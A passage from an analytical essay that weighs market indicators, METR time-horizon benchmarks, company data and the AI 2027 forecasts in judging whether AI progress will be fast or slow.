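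The second row probably overstates the case for the ranking, because it is based on the assumption that money would remove the same share of systemic harms at either speed. The American case against Google took nearly five years to reach a remedy. If AI changed the economy within two years, remedies might arrive too late, and the extra harm would be a weaker reason to spend money on systemic harms.

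### Evidence from markets and benchmarks

Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry.

The market indicators looked fairly normal in May. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson's evidence for slow effects on jobs was that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures are good evidence about harms that depend on adoption, though the gap in young people's hiring complicates that evidence. They provide almost no evidence about misuse or loss of control, which could become much more likely before any economic statistic changed.

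The best-known measure of capability is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. But people had been timed on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

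Independent checks support the trend more strongly than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

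METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes some new tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff did not find any of the new evaluations designed by models useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code, but much less easily on choosing a research direction. Someone who expects slow progress can reasonably cite this as evidence that rising time horizons exaggerate how close AI is to replacing researchers.

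### Evidence from inside the companies

Companies' records of real work also show a gap between benchmarks and practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

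Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. By his account, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. This is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of what AI can do at work. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, because agents that double their success rate in seven months are still improving quickly.

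The most influential evidence for fast progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation. METR estimated that the combined benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard each test question is, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

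METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. If so, AI alone makes progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. At the low end of the alternative estimates, the same calculation gives less than 1.1, a speedup that would hardly matter.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they exaggerated, the difference between 12 and 1.7 suggests that the speed of research depends heavily on things other than how fast each person works. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that other bottlenecks remain. But METR saw no sign of a bottleneck large enough to stop further acceleration.

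Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, as the blogger TheZvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also question whether METR can serve as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

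### Forecasts that moved together

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In August 2026, the group judged that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Under the group's most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

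Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed the forecast five days after METR's report. They now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. They roughly mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

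If the 35% to 65% range is treated as the probability of fast takeoff, it is above every limit in the table except 40%, which falls inside it. But these are forecasts of capability, and a superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily create a 10% chance of catastrophe. Governments or companies may also deliberately slow AI, which would make fast takeoff less likely.

The forecasts have also been unstable. When the scenario was published, three of its authors had median dates for human-level AI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. Later that year, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but such swings suggest that the latest dates could move again. Many of the people who became more alarmed in November were reacting to the same report, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had separate grounds.

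Other people who worry about catastrophe make more cautious forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. According to Mother Jones, the consensus among people who fear such risks is that they are more likely a few years away than a few months. Someone who doubts all these forecasts might still find it hard to be 88% sure that takeoff will be slow, as the first row of the table requires.

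### What would change each side's mind

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until *strong AGI*, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that AI won't be normal if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, partly because it would be better than people at moving on to new tasks once old ones were automated.

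The statement makes several popular kinds of evidence less useful. Both sides thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so a new benchmark record shouldn't change either side's view much. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029.

The overall speed of AI research is a better test. Both sides expected that, before strong AGI, automating one part of research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress would accelerate "but not dramatically so". A doubling of that speed at Anthropic would be evidence against this prediction if other investigators confirm it and it continues. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI develops its own successors. They expect a shortage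 of real-world data and other outside obstacles to limit it.

The five also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors only barely agreed. AI Futures Project's new forecast is hard to reconcile with that, so either the forecast will look far too early by the end of 2027 or the normal-technology view will be in serious doubt.

According to a commenter on the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People could argue for a long time about whether an existing product meets that test.

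The strongest evidence against AI Futures Project's forecast would probably be AI that keeps improving at code but stops improving at judgement. Halstead wrote in August that weaknesses in AI's reasoning and alignment might become the bottleneck, in which case the speed-up from AI could level off. METR's judgement tasks are an early attempt to measure judgement. A later finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had returned to their old rate of growth would also undermine the reason the group gave for its November forecast.

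A few companies hold much of the decisive evidence. Both sides warned in their statement that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and they wanted companies to publish more about their progress. Even complete openness about research would not settle the question of misuse, which also depends on the balance between attackers and defenders.
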